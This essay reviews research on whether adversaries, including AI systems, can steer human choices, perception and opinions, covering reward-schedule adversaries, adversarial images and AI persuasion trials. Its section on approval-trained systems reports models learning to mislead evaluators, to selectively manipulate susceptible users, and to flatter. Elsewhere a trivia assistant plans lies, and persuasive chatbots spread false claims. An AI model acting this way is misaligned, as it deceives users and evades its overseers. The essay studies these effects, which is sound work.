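A model can predict someone's behaviour very well without showing how to influence it. If a recovering alcoholic has refused every drink for ten years, anyone can predict that he will refuse the next one, but the prediction doesn't show what would make him accept. Firm resolve makes a person easier to predict but harder to control, so accurate predictions are not in themselves evidence for the strong claim.

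A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs may be wrong about the unusual ones an adversary would choose. In an invented example, an adversary uses a model to predict the effects of 10,000 messages. The true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the model's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2. The highest predicted effect will typically be about 8.6 points, but that message's true effect will be only about 1.7. Most of the prediction is error, because choosing the highest prediction favours messages whose effects the model overestimates.

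Even with this poor model, he gains nearly half of the 3.9 or so points that a perfect model would have gained him. But the example assumes that the model is no worse on strange messages than on ordinary ones, and the evidence from Centaur and its successors suggests that it would be worse. When Oh and Gobet hid the content of the experiments, their models did worse than guessing. A model that gave even odds when it lacked information would have matched guessing, but these models gave confident wrong answers. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur, unlike a human target, can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed.

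On the other hand, a crude model may be enough for an adversary who can act many times. If each remark in a long conversation moves someone one step towards or away from the adversary's goal, and the adversary picks a helpful remark 55 per cent of the time, a single remark achieves almost nothing. After 100 remarks, however, the adversary is ahead about four times in five, and after 1,000 he is almost certain to be ahead, by about 100 steps on average. This assumes that the steps add up without fading, and that the target neither gets suspicious nor leaves. Researchers have trained adversaries against a learner model, which is trained on human choices and stands in for a person. The adversaries' success with real people is a better test of such assumptions than the model's accuracy.

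### Watching people and intervening

Someone who only watches people may be unable to tell why they behave as they do. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised person who repeatedly chooses between options, such as slot machines, and learns from the results. The observer in the proof sees the choices but not the payouts.

Suppose two machines pay out 80 and 40 per cent of the time, and a person playing them fails to notice half of all wins. The machines seem to this person to pay out 40 and 20 per cent of the time. An unbiased person playing machines that really paid out at those rates would behave exactly the same way, so an observer could only guess which person was biased, however long they watched.

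Intervening can help an observer detect some biases. If the observer makes one machine pay nothing for many turns, an unbiased person learns to avoid it, while a person with strong confirmation bias keeps playing it because they discount losses that contradict a confident belief. The test works only for biases that depend on what the person already believes. It can't detect the person who overlooks half of all wins, because the machine produces no wins to overlook during the test.

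These proofs support the distinction between prediction and control, since two people can behave identically until somebody changes their circumstances. They are less reassuring about real adversaries. A website's owner can do more than watch users, because the owner usually knows what the site has shown each of them and can change it at will. Biechy and colleagues also prove that a person with this confirmation bias may get stuck permanently on a worse machine after a run of apparent wins. An adversary could presumably arrange such a run.

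### Is the brain too noisy to exploit?

Noise in human behaviour limits how certain an adversary can be about one person, but he may care only about the average, so he may still be able to exploit behaviour that some sceptics consider too noisy. Suppose that 100,000 people each have a 50 per cent chance of buying a product, and that an advertisement raises this to 55 per cent. Even a perfect model would be right about a given person's purchase only 55 per cent of the time, and nobody could tell which buyers the advertisement had persuaded. Yet sales would rise by about 5,000, while chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 300. Many of the experiments that GPT-4 forecast well measured average effects of this kind.

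The amount of noise also depends on the input. A noise ceiling applies only to the questions researchers asked, and an adversary can look for others that people answer more consistently. For example, almost everyone sees the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, even though people's choices between gambles can be erratic.

Noise makes small improvements harder to detect, and it is also a serious obstacle for an adversary who needs a particular guard to open a particular door. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 92 per cent of the time, so noise would help an adversary who could keep trying. But a 5 per cent success rate might instead mean that one guard in twenty always gives in and the others never do, in which case repeated attempts on a guard who never gives in would achieve nothing. Testing many guards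 once each and averaging the results would not reveal which of the two cases is true.

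## Experiments in which a machine searches for inputs that steer people

Several research groups have had a program search for inputs that push people towards a chosen response, then tried those inputs on volunteers. This tests for undiscovered exploits more directly than prediction does. The volunteers won't respond as planned if the program's model of people is wrong. If the program has found a weakness that psychologists missed, its tactics should look unfamiliar.

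### An adversary trained on a learner model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their adversaries in three stages. They first recorded volunteers playing a simple game and trained a small recurrent neural network, the learner model, to predict each next choice. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the game, here at most ten numbers, and updates it after every turn.

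They then froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. The adversary controlled what happened to the learner model in the game and earned a reward whenever the learner model behaved as the researchers wanted. Some versions trained for 900,000 steps, far too many to run with live volunteers.

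Finally, new volunteers played against the trained adversary. In most of these games, the learner model updated its summary from the volunteer's choices, and the adversary used that summary to select its next action.

In one game, a participant chose between two squares 100 times and after each choice saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary secretly decided whether each square would pay. Its objective was to make the participant choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It couldn't make the target pay more, because it had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square. The 157 new participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected of people with no preference.

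In simulated games, the adversary rewarded choices of the target often at first and then only occasionally, which kept players choosing it while saving rewards for later. Once a player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player missed most of them. Some simulated players tried the other square, got no reward and went back to the target on the next turn. The adversary learned to assign a reward to the other square on that turn.

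Psychologists have known for decades that occasional rewards can keep a habit going, so the search mostly combined and timed familiar methods. It is also doubtful how much of the effect depends on a weakness, because participants rarely saw the other square produce a reward, and favouring whatever has produced more rewards so far is a sensible policy. Like the investors in the Emulex hoax, they may have reasoned fairly well from rigged information.

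The adversary did somewhat better in simulation, where the learner model chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time. About three-quarters of its effect therefore carried over to real people. Its success depended on the model it was trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula in which a learner keeps a running estimate of each option's value. When they tested that adversary on the learner model trained on human data, the model chose the target only 58.1 per cent of the time.

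Another game tested attention. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary had no information about the individual player and controlled only the order of the shapes, which it chose to cause as many mistakes as possible. The 139 people who saw its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people slip more often, but not so close together that people would become alert. This exploited a weakness that was already well known, since attention flags during dull work.

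In the last game, participants received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to the adversary. The amount tripled on the way, and the adversary chose how much to send back. One version of the adversary, which aimed to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 opponents than a program that repaid at random. Confidence tricksters use the same method, but the adversary arrived at it without being given any information about trust. A version that aimed to make both players' earnings equal also succeeded, so the same search technique can steer people towards outcomes they might welcome.

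A 2026 follow-up, *Attractor Inversion* by George, Iyer and colleagues, tries to explain how such adversaries work. It replaces the learner model with a network that summarises a player's history in four numbers, and proposes a way to check whether a reward schedule is covertly steering people. A four-number summary performed best in all 25 rounds of testing on held-out data. If so few numbers are enough to model the players, the habits that the adversary used are probably quite simple.

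### A competition between models and intuition

The game with two squares comes from the Choice Engineering Competition. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether quantitative models steer people better than psychological intuition does. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to spread 25 payouts for each option over 100 turns, too many to test them all, so a designer has to rely on a model or on intuition.

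In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a schedule optimised for the right model of learning made simulated players choose the target 64 per cent of the time. The figure was 55 per cent for a naive schedule and 53 per cent for one optimised for the wrong model. An adversary with a bad model may therefore do no better than one who doesn't optimise.

More than 3,000 people took part in the competition, which had one track for schedules fixed in advance. According to *Beyond intuition* (2025), Hebrew University's summary of the results published by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, the winner of this track used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following recent trends and sticking with the previous choice. The summary reports that the winning schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition.

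*Behind RaCaS*, by a member of a rival team, reports that the team's best intuitive schedule got people to choose the target about 64 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the winner's rate. Both accounts could be true if the model beat the intuitive schedules as a group but not the best of them.

In the other track, programs could respond to each player's choices, and one based on intuition won outright. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this program, RaCaS, which Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem designed by hand. At first, every second choice of the target paid off, then every third, every fourth and finally every fifth, so a player who stuck with the target could keep working out new patterns. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until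 the player returned to the target. RaCaS scheduled the other option's payouts for when a player committed to the target would miss them, and left any remaining ones to the end of the game.

Its 262 players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time on average, a large effect (d = 1.16) and about 5 percentage points above the best fixed schedule. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained scored 70 per cent under the same rules. The two experiments used different participants, so the comparison could have missed a true difference of a few points, but there is no sign that automated search did better than a good human idea. The designers got the idea when colleagues trying out their earlier schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic.

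This counts against the middle claim, at least for this game. Conditions were nearly ideal for a machine search, since the machine could easily simulate the players and had a record of every choice they made. If a much stronger exploit existed, a trained adversary had a good chance of finding it.

It is less clear whether RaCaS found a new weakness. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that earlier research had suggested regularity attracts people, but that there was little direct evidence that people value it for its own sake. They can't tell whether players wanted predictability, enjoyed a feeling of control or were avoiding risk. Some of the preference may also have been reasonable, since the study's averages imply that the target paid off on roughly 27 per cent of the turns when players chose it, compared with about 21 per cent for the other option.

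Still, people who stuck to a pattern earned less. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 payouts on average, while the rest collected 24.6, a difference of about three cents. Nobody in the game had any prior reason to prefer one option, whereas a person choosing a bank or a spouse has other information and more to lose. The method might transfer better to an app or a computer game, whose owner controls when the rewards arrive.

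### A dishonest teammate

An adversary can also mislead people by giving bad advice. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. After discussing their answers, the students divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so trusting a teammate who was right was as valuable as knowing the answer.

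For ten rounds the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. In each of the remaining fifteen, it decided whether to lie by weighing the damage a lie would do against the trust it would lose, which it predicted with a model of how the team's trust would change. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that answer was wrong.

Thirteen teams faced an assistant whose model was a neural network trained on data from human players, and their scores fell significantly. The other twelve teams faced an assistant whose model was based on psychological theory, in which trust depends on counts of past successes and failures. Their scores also fell, but chance could explain the drop (p = 0.12). The difference between the two groups was significant, so the assistant was a more effective adversary when it used the model trained on data.

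However, no team had an assistant that became less accurate without planning its lies. A team will lose points whenever its assistant starts giving wrong answers, until the team stops trusting it, so some of the fall probably needed no manipulation. Musaffar and colleagues also gave the record of each game to four language models and had them divide the points. All four did worse during the attack, which makes it less likely that the attack depended on a weakness peculiar to humans.

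The students noticed and gave fewer and fewer points to the answers that the assistant chose, though Musaffar and colleagues say this came too late to prevent the damage. Trivia also helps the adversary because everyone learns the correct answer immediately, and the adversary's model relies on that information. Few real decisions provide it, and the researchers believe their attack would be largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

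### Pictures computed on neural networks

Searches for small changes to pictures have produced results that surprised people more. To fool an image-recognition network, an attacker starts with a picture X and a label that the network should wrongly give it. The attacker then looks for a picture X′ that makes

−ln P(wrong label given X′)

as small as possible, without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε. The network's internals reveal which way to shift each pixel to make the wrong label more likely, so a program can take many small steps in that direction. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, did this on ten networks together and showed the resulting pictures to 38 people.

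Participants had to say which of two things a picture showed, such as a cat or a dog. They saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to stop them from studying the afterimage. The changes to the pictures went up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which was noticeable but too little to change the answer of someone with unlimited time to look.

The changes made people less accurate. To check whether any speckling would have done the same, the researchers also added each change upside down, and this reduced accuracy less. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling a picture of an aeroplane a cat or a dog. They chose the answer that the search had aimed at more often than chance would predict, so the attacker had some control over which mistake they made.

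In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and had to say, for instance, which looked more like a cat. They picked the version that the search had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

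Surprisingly, such faint changes affect even people who have time to look. But people had to choose one of the pictures, and they could do so without believing that either showed a cat. The researchers stress that the changes affected networks far more than people. They worry that someone could exploit these shared sensitivities, though they did not test any practical use.

Gaziv and colleagues (2023) got much larger effects by computing the changes on "robustified" networks, which are trained on adversarial examples until small changes no longer fool them easily. Small changes computed on standard networks barely affected people's answers, but changes of the same overall size computed on robustified networks often made people report a different kind of object, and the researchers could choose in advance which kind.

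### Why the changes carry over to people

Changes to an image that fool one network often fool others with a different design or different training data. The usual explanation is that they all learned from photographs of the same world, so they rely on some of the same features to tell a cat from a dog. A change that fools ten networks at once has probably altered some of these shared features. If the human visual system also uses some of them, the change should influence people too.

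Elsayed and colleagues improved their chances of influencing people by giving each network an input filter that blurs a picture as the eye does, leaving it sharp in the centre and coarser towards the edges. This kept the search from relying on details that the human eye would miss. Showing people the picture only briefly may also have helped, because it left the brain little time for feedback processing, which these networks lack.

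Robustified networks probably work better for a related reason. A standard network can use any pattern that helps it predict the label, including faint textures that mean nothing to people. Training on adversarial examples makes those textures unreliable, so the network has to use features that are harder to disturb, such as the shape of an ear. To fool it, the search has to produce something that also looks a little like an ear to a person.

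This explanation makes it harder to say that the viewer is mistaken. If a search adds dog-like features to a picture of a cat, a person who finds the result more dog-like is partly right. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that their changes were too small to alter what the picture really showed. That is reasonable for a change of 2 steps in 255, but stronger changes are closer to a painter turning a shadow into a face with a few strokes.

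Critics also doubt that people and networks respond to images as similarly as some experiments suggest. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people could often guess which label a network would give to a picture that looks like nonsense. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) tested whether this depends on which alternative labels people are offered. One picture, which a network confidently labelled a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve. The researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which share that feature. Across their experiments, agreement between people and networks was much weaker than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and for some kinds of picture it disappeared.

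Small changes to ordinary photographs are nevertheless the best example so far of a machine search finding something people had not expected. Elsayed and colleagues write that, before their experiment, such changes were generally thought to have no effect on human perception. Their result supports the weak claim and fits the expectation that undiscovered weaknesses involve new kinds of input. Unlike the theorem about adversarial examples, these experiments produced inputs that fooled people and measured their effect.

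As exploits, however, the pictures have the same limitation as the Müller-Lyer illusion. Choosing what a picture seems to show doesn't give an attacker control over what the viewer does next. Altered pictures might matter where people make many quick judgements from images, as baggage screeners do, if the attacker could alter those images. In a later study, Talbot and colleagues (2025) did find an effect that outlasted the pictures, though a helpful one. They used a robustified network to make training pictures easier to recognise, and people who trained on those pictures were afterwards better at classifying unaltered ones.

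### Sentences chosen for their effect on the brain

Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, searched for sentences that would strongly activate or suppress the language network, a set of brain areas that respond to language. They scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, then fitted a formula that used a GPT model's internal states to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the network. They used the formula to pick, from about 1.8 million other sentences, those predicted to produce the most and the least activity.

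The selected sentences worked as predicted in new participants. Sentences that were surprising but still partly made sense produced the strongest responses, while plain, predictable ones produced little activity. People might have guessed this pattern, since unexpected wording takes more effort to read.

The researchers controlled only how active certain brain areas were, and more activity in the language network doesn't make a reader believe a sentence or act on it. The study is more useful as evidence about method. Sentences found with a model fitted to five people also worked on others, so an adversary who wanted some other measurable response might not need to start over with each target. He would still need a measurement that tracks the outcome he wants, and no existing brain scan measures how strong a person's resolve is.

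### Systems rewarded for human approval

In all these experiments, researchers set out to steer people. A search can also find ways to mislead people when its designers only wanted to please them. Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The second model is in effect a learner model of the raters. If the raters tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the training rewards that answer as much as a correct one.

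In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote programs, and human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, but training made them better at convincing the evaluators without making them better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

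These effects on real people are large, and being wrong about whether an answer is correct is closer to ordinary deception than misjudging a picture is. But the evaluators had little time and were checking work that was hard for them, and it was already known that fluent, confident work can hide mistakes from a hurried reader. They would presumably have caught more of the errors with more time or better tools.

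In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on the approval of users, all simulated by other language models. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate users when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

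This makes it plausible that a search could find an exploit that works on very few people. However, the researchers had decided which simulated users would respond to manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can find susceptible people if they exist and reveal themselves in conversation, but not how many real people are susceptible or what would work on them.

In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had probably weakened the checks on flattery. People's weakness for flattery is well known, but nobody at the company had intended to exploit it, and the tests before release had not stopped the update. Training on user ratings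 could also lead a model to a method of influence that nobody recognises, and the company might notice only that its ratings had gone up.

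## Randomised trials of persuasion

Chatbots rewarded for people's approval can learn to mislead them as a side effect. In other experiments, researchers have told language models to change people's opinions and measured how far those opinions moved. These experiments test persuasion, which here means trying to change someone's attitude or action with openly offered arguments or appeals. Some models outperformed every group of human experts they competed against, so they come closer than anything yet to the adversary that believers in undiscovered exploits imagine. The question is again whether methods that human persuaders already use can explain the models' success.

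### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model tried to win the participant over to a given side of one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100. Across the conditions, their final ratings were on average 9.4 percentage points further towards the model's side than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

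Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase should add about 3.2. The trend was too weak to detect among commercial models. Two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because their post-training differed. Post-training is the further training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

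Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. They had more success with a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least a dozen candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

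The reward model served as a learner model, so this was a small automated search for persuasive inputs. It didn't search very far. The best of 20 replies is typically about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average one, and the 20 would almost never include a reply that the chatbot would write once in a million attempts.

The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on these plus nine facts such as age and party. This personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. If each mind had its own weak spot, a persuader should gain a lot from knowing who it is talking to. However, a model without this information could still respond to whatever the person wrote, so the comparison doesn't capture the whole value of tailoring.

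### More claims and less accuracy

The models' instructions named one of eight strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that political scientists have recommended did worse than the simple instruction. These were moral reframing, in which the persuader argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

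Much of this pattern follows claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. The researchers trained the reward model only to predict changes of opinion, but it also raised the number of claims in the open models' conversations. A search that was free to favour any kind of reply therefore moved at least partly towards a method that persuaders already knew.

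Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o this was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

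The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 trial also led to the prediction that, if persuasion depends on the amount of information, a machine that produces information almost instantly might out-persuade even elite humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They published the results in June 2026 and revised them in November.

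The human persuaders included laypeople, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could research the issues in advance and competed for cash bonuses. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions in writing, usually for about 14 minutes, and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

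The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with a neutral conversation. They beat laypeople by 8.2 points, elite debaters by 4.6 and canvassers by 5.9. (The gap for debaters was 6.0 points when the researchers compared them only with AI conversations from the same experiment.)

Individual talent made little difference. The standard deviation between persuaders of the same class was only about 0.7 points, and none was more persuasive than the AI. No persuader showed an exceptional gift when typing to strangers. Some people who expect superhuman persuasion point to such gifts in salespeople and cult leaders, and imagine a machine that combines them all.

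A second experiment gave 43 debaters a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what it would have written at important moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. It normally replied within a second, in messages averaging 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day to bring the running average down to the debaters' level. The constrained AI wrote 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving no detectable difference between it and the coached debaters.

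### Does the number of claims explain the advantage?

The constrained AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 human and AI conditions, a linear fit to the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive impact between conditions (R² = 0.89). The relationship was equally close among humans alone.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the AI had any advantage left once they allowed for claims. Leaving out the usual adjustments, their model was

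opinion afterwards = a + b × log(number of claims) + c × (1 if the persuader is human, 0 if AI).

If the AI had some other means of influence that humans lack, c, the difference between humans and an AI making the same number of claims, should be clearly negative. Without the constrained AI, c was −0.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.0 to 1.1. With it included, c was 1.4, slightly in the humans' favour. The data therefore show no sign of an additional advantage, although they do not rule out one of up to about 3 points.

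Participants' ratings fit the same explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

However, nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The slower AI also wrote fewer words and gave people more time to think between messages, and any of these changes could have reduced its effect. A persuader who makes many claims may also differ in other ways, such as answering objections more thoroughly.

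Even if claims are what persuade people, Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell why. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last of these is clearly a weakness, since people who respond to relevant arguments are often reasoning well.

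Persuading people with a large number of claims is an old method. In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that people with little at stake were swayed by the number of arguments, while people with more at stake paid closer attention to their quality. Debaters call flooding an opponent with claims the "Gish gallop", after the creationist Duane Gish. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* reports on a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson that compares the chatbots' method to the Gish gallop. AI uses this known method on a larger scale, producing claims faster than any human can type. This counts against the middle claim for these systems, because they moved people further than human experts did without any apparent use of an undiscovered weakness.

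### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to forbid a chatbot to use facts and measure how persuasive it still is. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts* with people who believed conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, GPT-4 argued against a theory that the participant had described. With the usual instructions, it reduced belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

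GPT-4 evidently had no hidden emotional technique that persuaded people as well as evidence did. But it had not been trained to persuade people without facts, and a model that had been might do better.

When they asked the model to be brief, its replies halved in length and its claims fell from about 26 per conversation to 18, yet the effect did not shrink. This does not show that claim density is unimportant, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points and the expected loss was smaller. If the whole of the constrained AI's 4.2-point loss came from making 12 claims instead of 37, each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by about 2.6 points, and going from 26 to 18 should reduce it by about 1.5. Costello and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on finding the right counterevidence rather than on the volume of facts.

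In their second experiment, conversations with GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a control group that talked about something unrelated. A single tailored message had about 79 per cent of the effect of the full conversation. The size of the effect is surprising, because many researchers had assumed that no brief presentation of evidence could durably change such beliefs. But they had underestimated how well people respond to good reasons, which is hardly evidence of a new weakness.

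This result comes a little closer to the strong claim than results on policy opinions do, because participants began at about 80 on the scale. However, only 23 per cent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, and participants had not resolved to keep believing.

Flattery might be another hidden route to persuasion, but a recent study of spoken conversations provides some evidence against it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports no association between how sycophantic a model was and how far people's opinions moved. However, the models validated what people said in at least 94 per cent of conversations, which left few conversations without validation for comparison.

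### When people know the purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) came close to an independent replication of the 2025 trial. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The conversations covered 60 of the issues on which the earlier models had been most persuasive, and opinions shifted by 12.6 points. The experiment had no comparison group that went without a persuasive conversation, so part of the shift might have happened anyway. The choice of issues also makes the figure higher than it would be for politics in general.

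Telling people they were talking to an AI made no difference, probably because nearly all already knew. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim. In this group, opinions shifted by only 6.3 points, although the chatbot was the same.

About half of the effect therefore depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was for. Most of us would want to know whether an adviser is working for a campaign, so it is hard to argue that people would endorse this half on reflection. But advertisers have long hidden their purposes, and the other half persisted even when the chatbot's purpose was fully disclosed. Trials in which a chatbot hides a harmful motive test this kind of influence more directly.

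Costello and colleagues also told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and this did not detectably reduce its effect. They estimated a reduction of 1.8 points, but the uncertainty range reached about 6, so they could have missed a halving of the effect. Reading a chatbot's instruction to conceal its aim is probably also more alarming than hearing that it intends to persuade.

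### False claims that nobody screened out

The experiments do reveal one weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When more of a persuader's claims were false, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

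Most listeners can't check evidence in a quarter of an hour, and a false statistic looks just like a real one. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the view that persuasion that requires evidence is limited by what anyone can reasonably claim about reality. That would be true if listeners could check the evidence.

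Trusting a partner whose claims are mostly true may be sensible, as trusting the newswire was for most investors in the Emulex hoax. Still, being persuaded as much by the false claims as by the true ones is an error that nobody would endorse on reflection. An adversary can use this error to push people towards any position, because claims can be invented for any side of an issue, but liars have always relied on it.

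### Donations

People can change their opinions on policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked about Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with a control conversation, while the AI increased it by 21.3p. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since it raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

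The claim-density explanation is less secure here. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve, but earlier research had found that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven tactics the researchers asked about. The gaps were largest for helping people plan how they would act and for building from small commitments to larger ones. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Fundraisers already know those two tactics well, so even if the AI relied on them, it had not discovered anything new.

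Linch (2026) doubts, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, that we can learn much about ordinary donations from decisions about less than a pound. The setting was also unfamiliar to people who usually raise money face to face.

### How long the effects last

The effects on opinion mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

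The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'. It might have done so if people had simply been too overwhelmed to argue back, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. But so little of either effect remained that the comparison is a weak test of this explanation.

Other trials found more lasting effects. In the 2025 trial, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Costello and colleagues report that the effect in their original study of conspiracy beliefs had not noticeably faded after two months. Evidence against a specific theory may be easier to remember than many arguments about a policy a person rarely thinks about. An adversary could try to renew a fading effect by talking to people repeatedly, but these trials did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

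### Already superhuman, or close to a ceiling?

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, presented the June results under the heading "Superpersuasion", as evidence that machines already persuade better than people do. The AI beat experts who had strong incentives, and coaching did not close the gap. In June the researchers described those experts as the most prepared and expert people they could recruit. By November they had more cautiously limited their claim to the experts they had tested and to text-based conversation, and they noted that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

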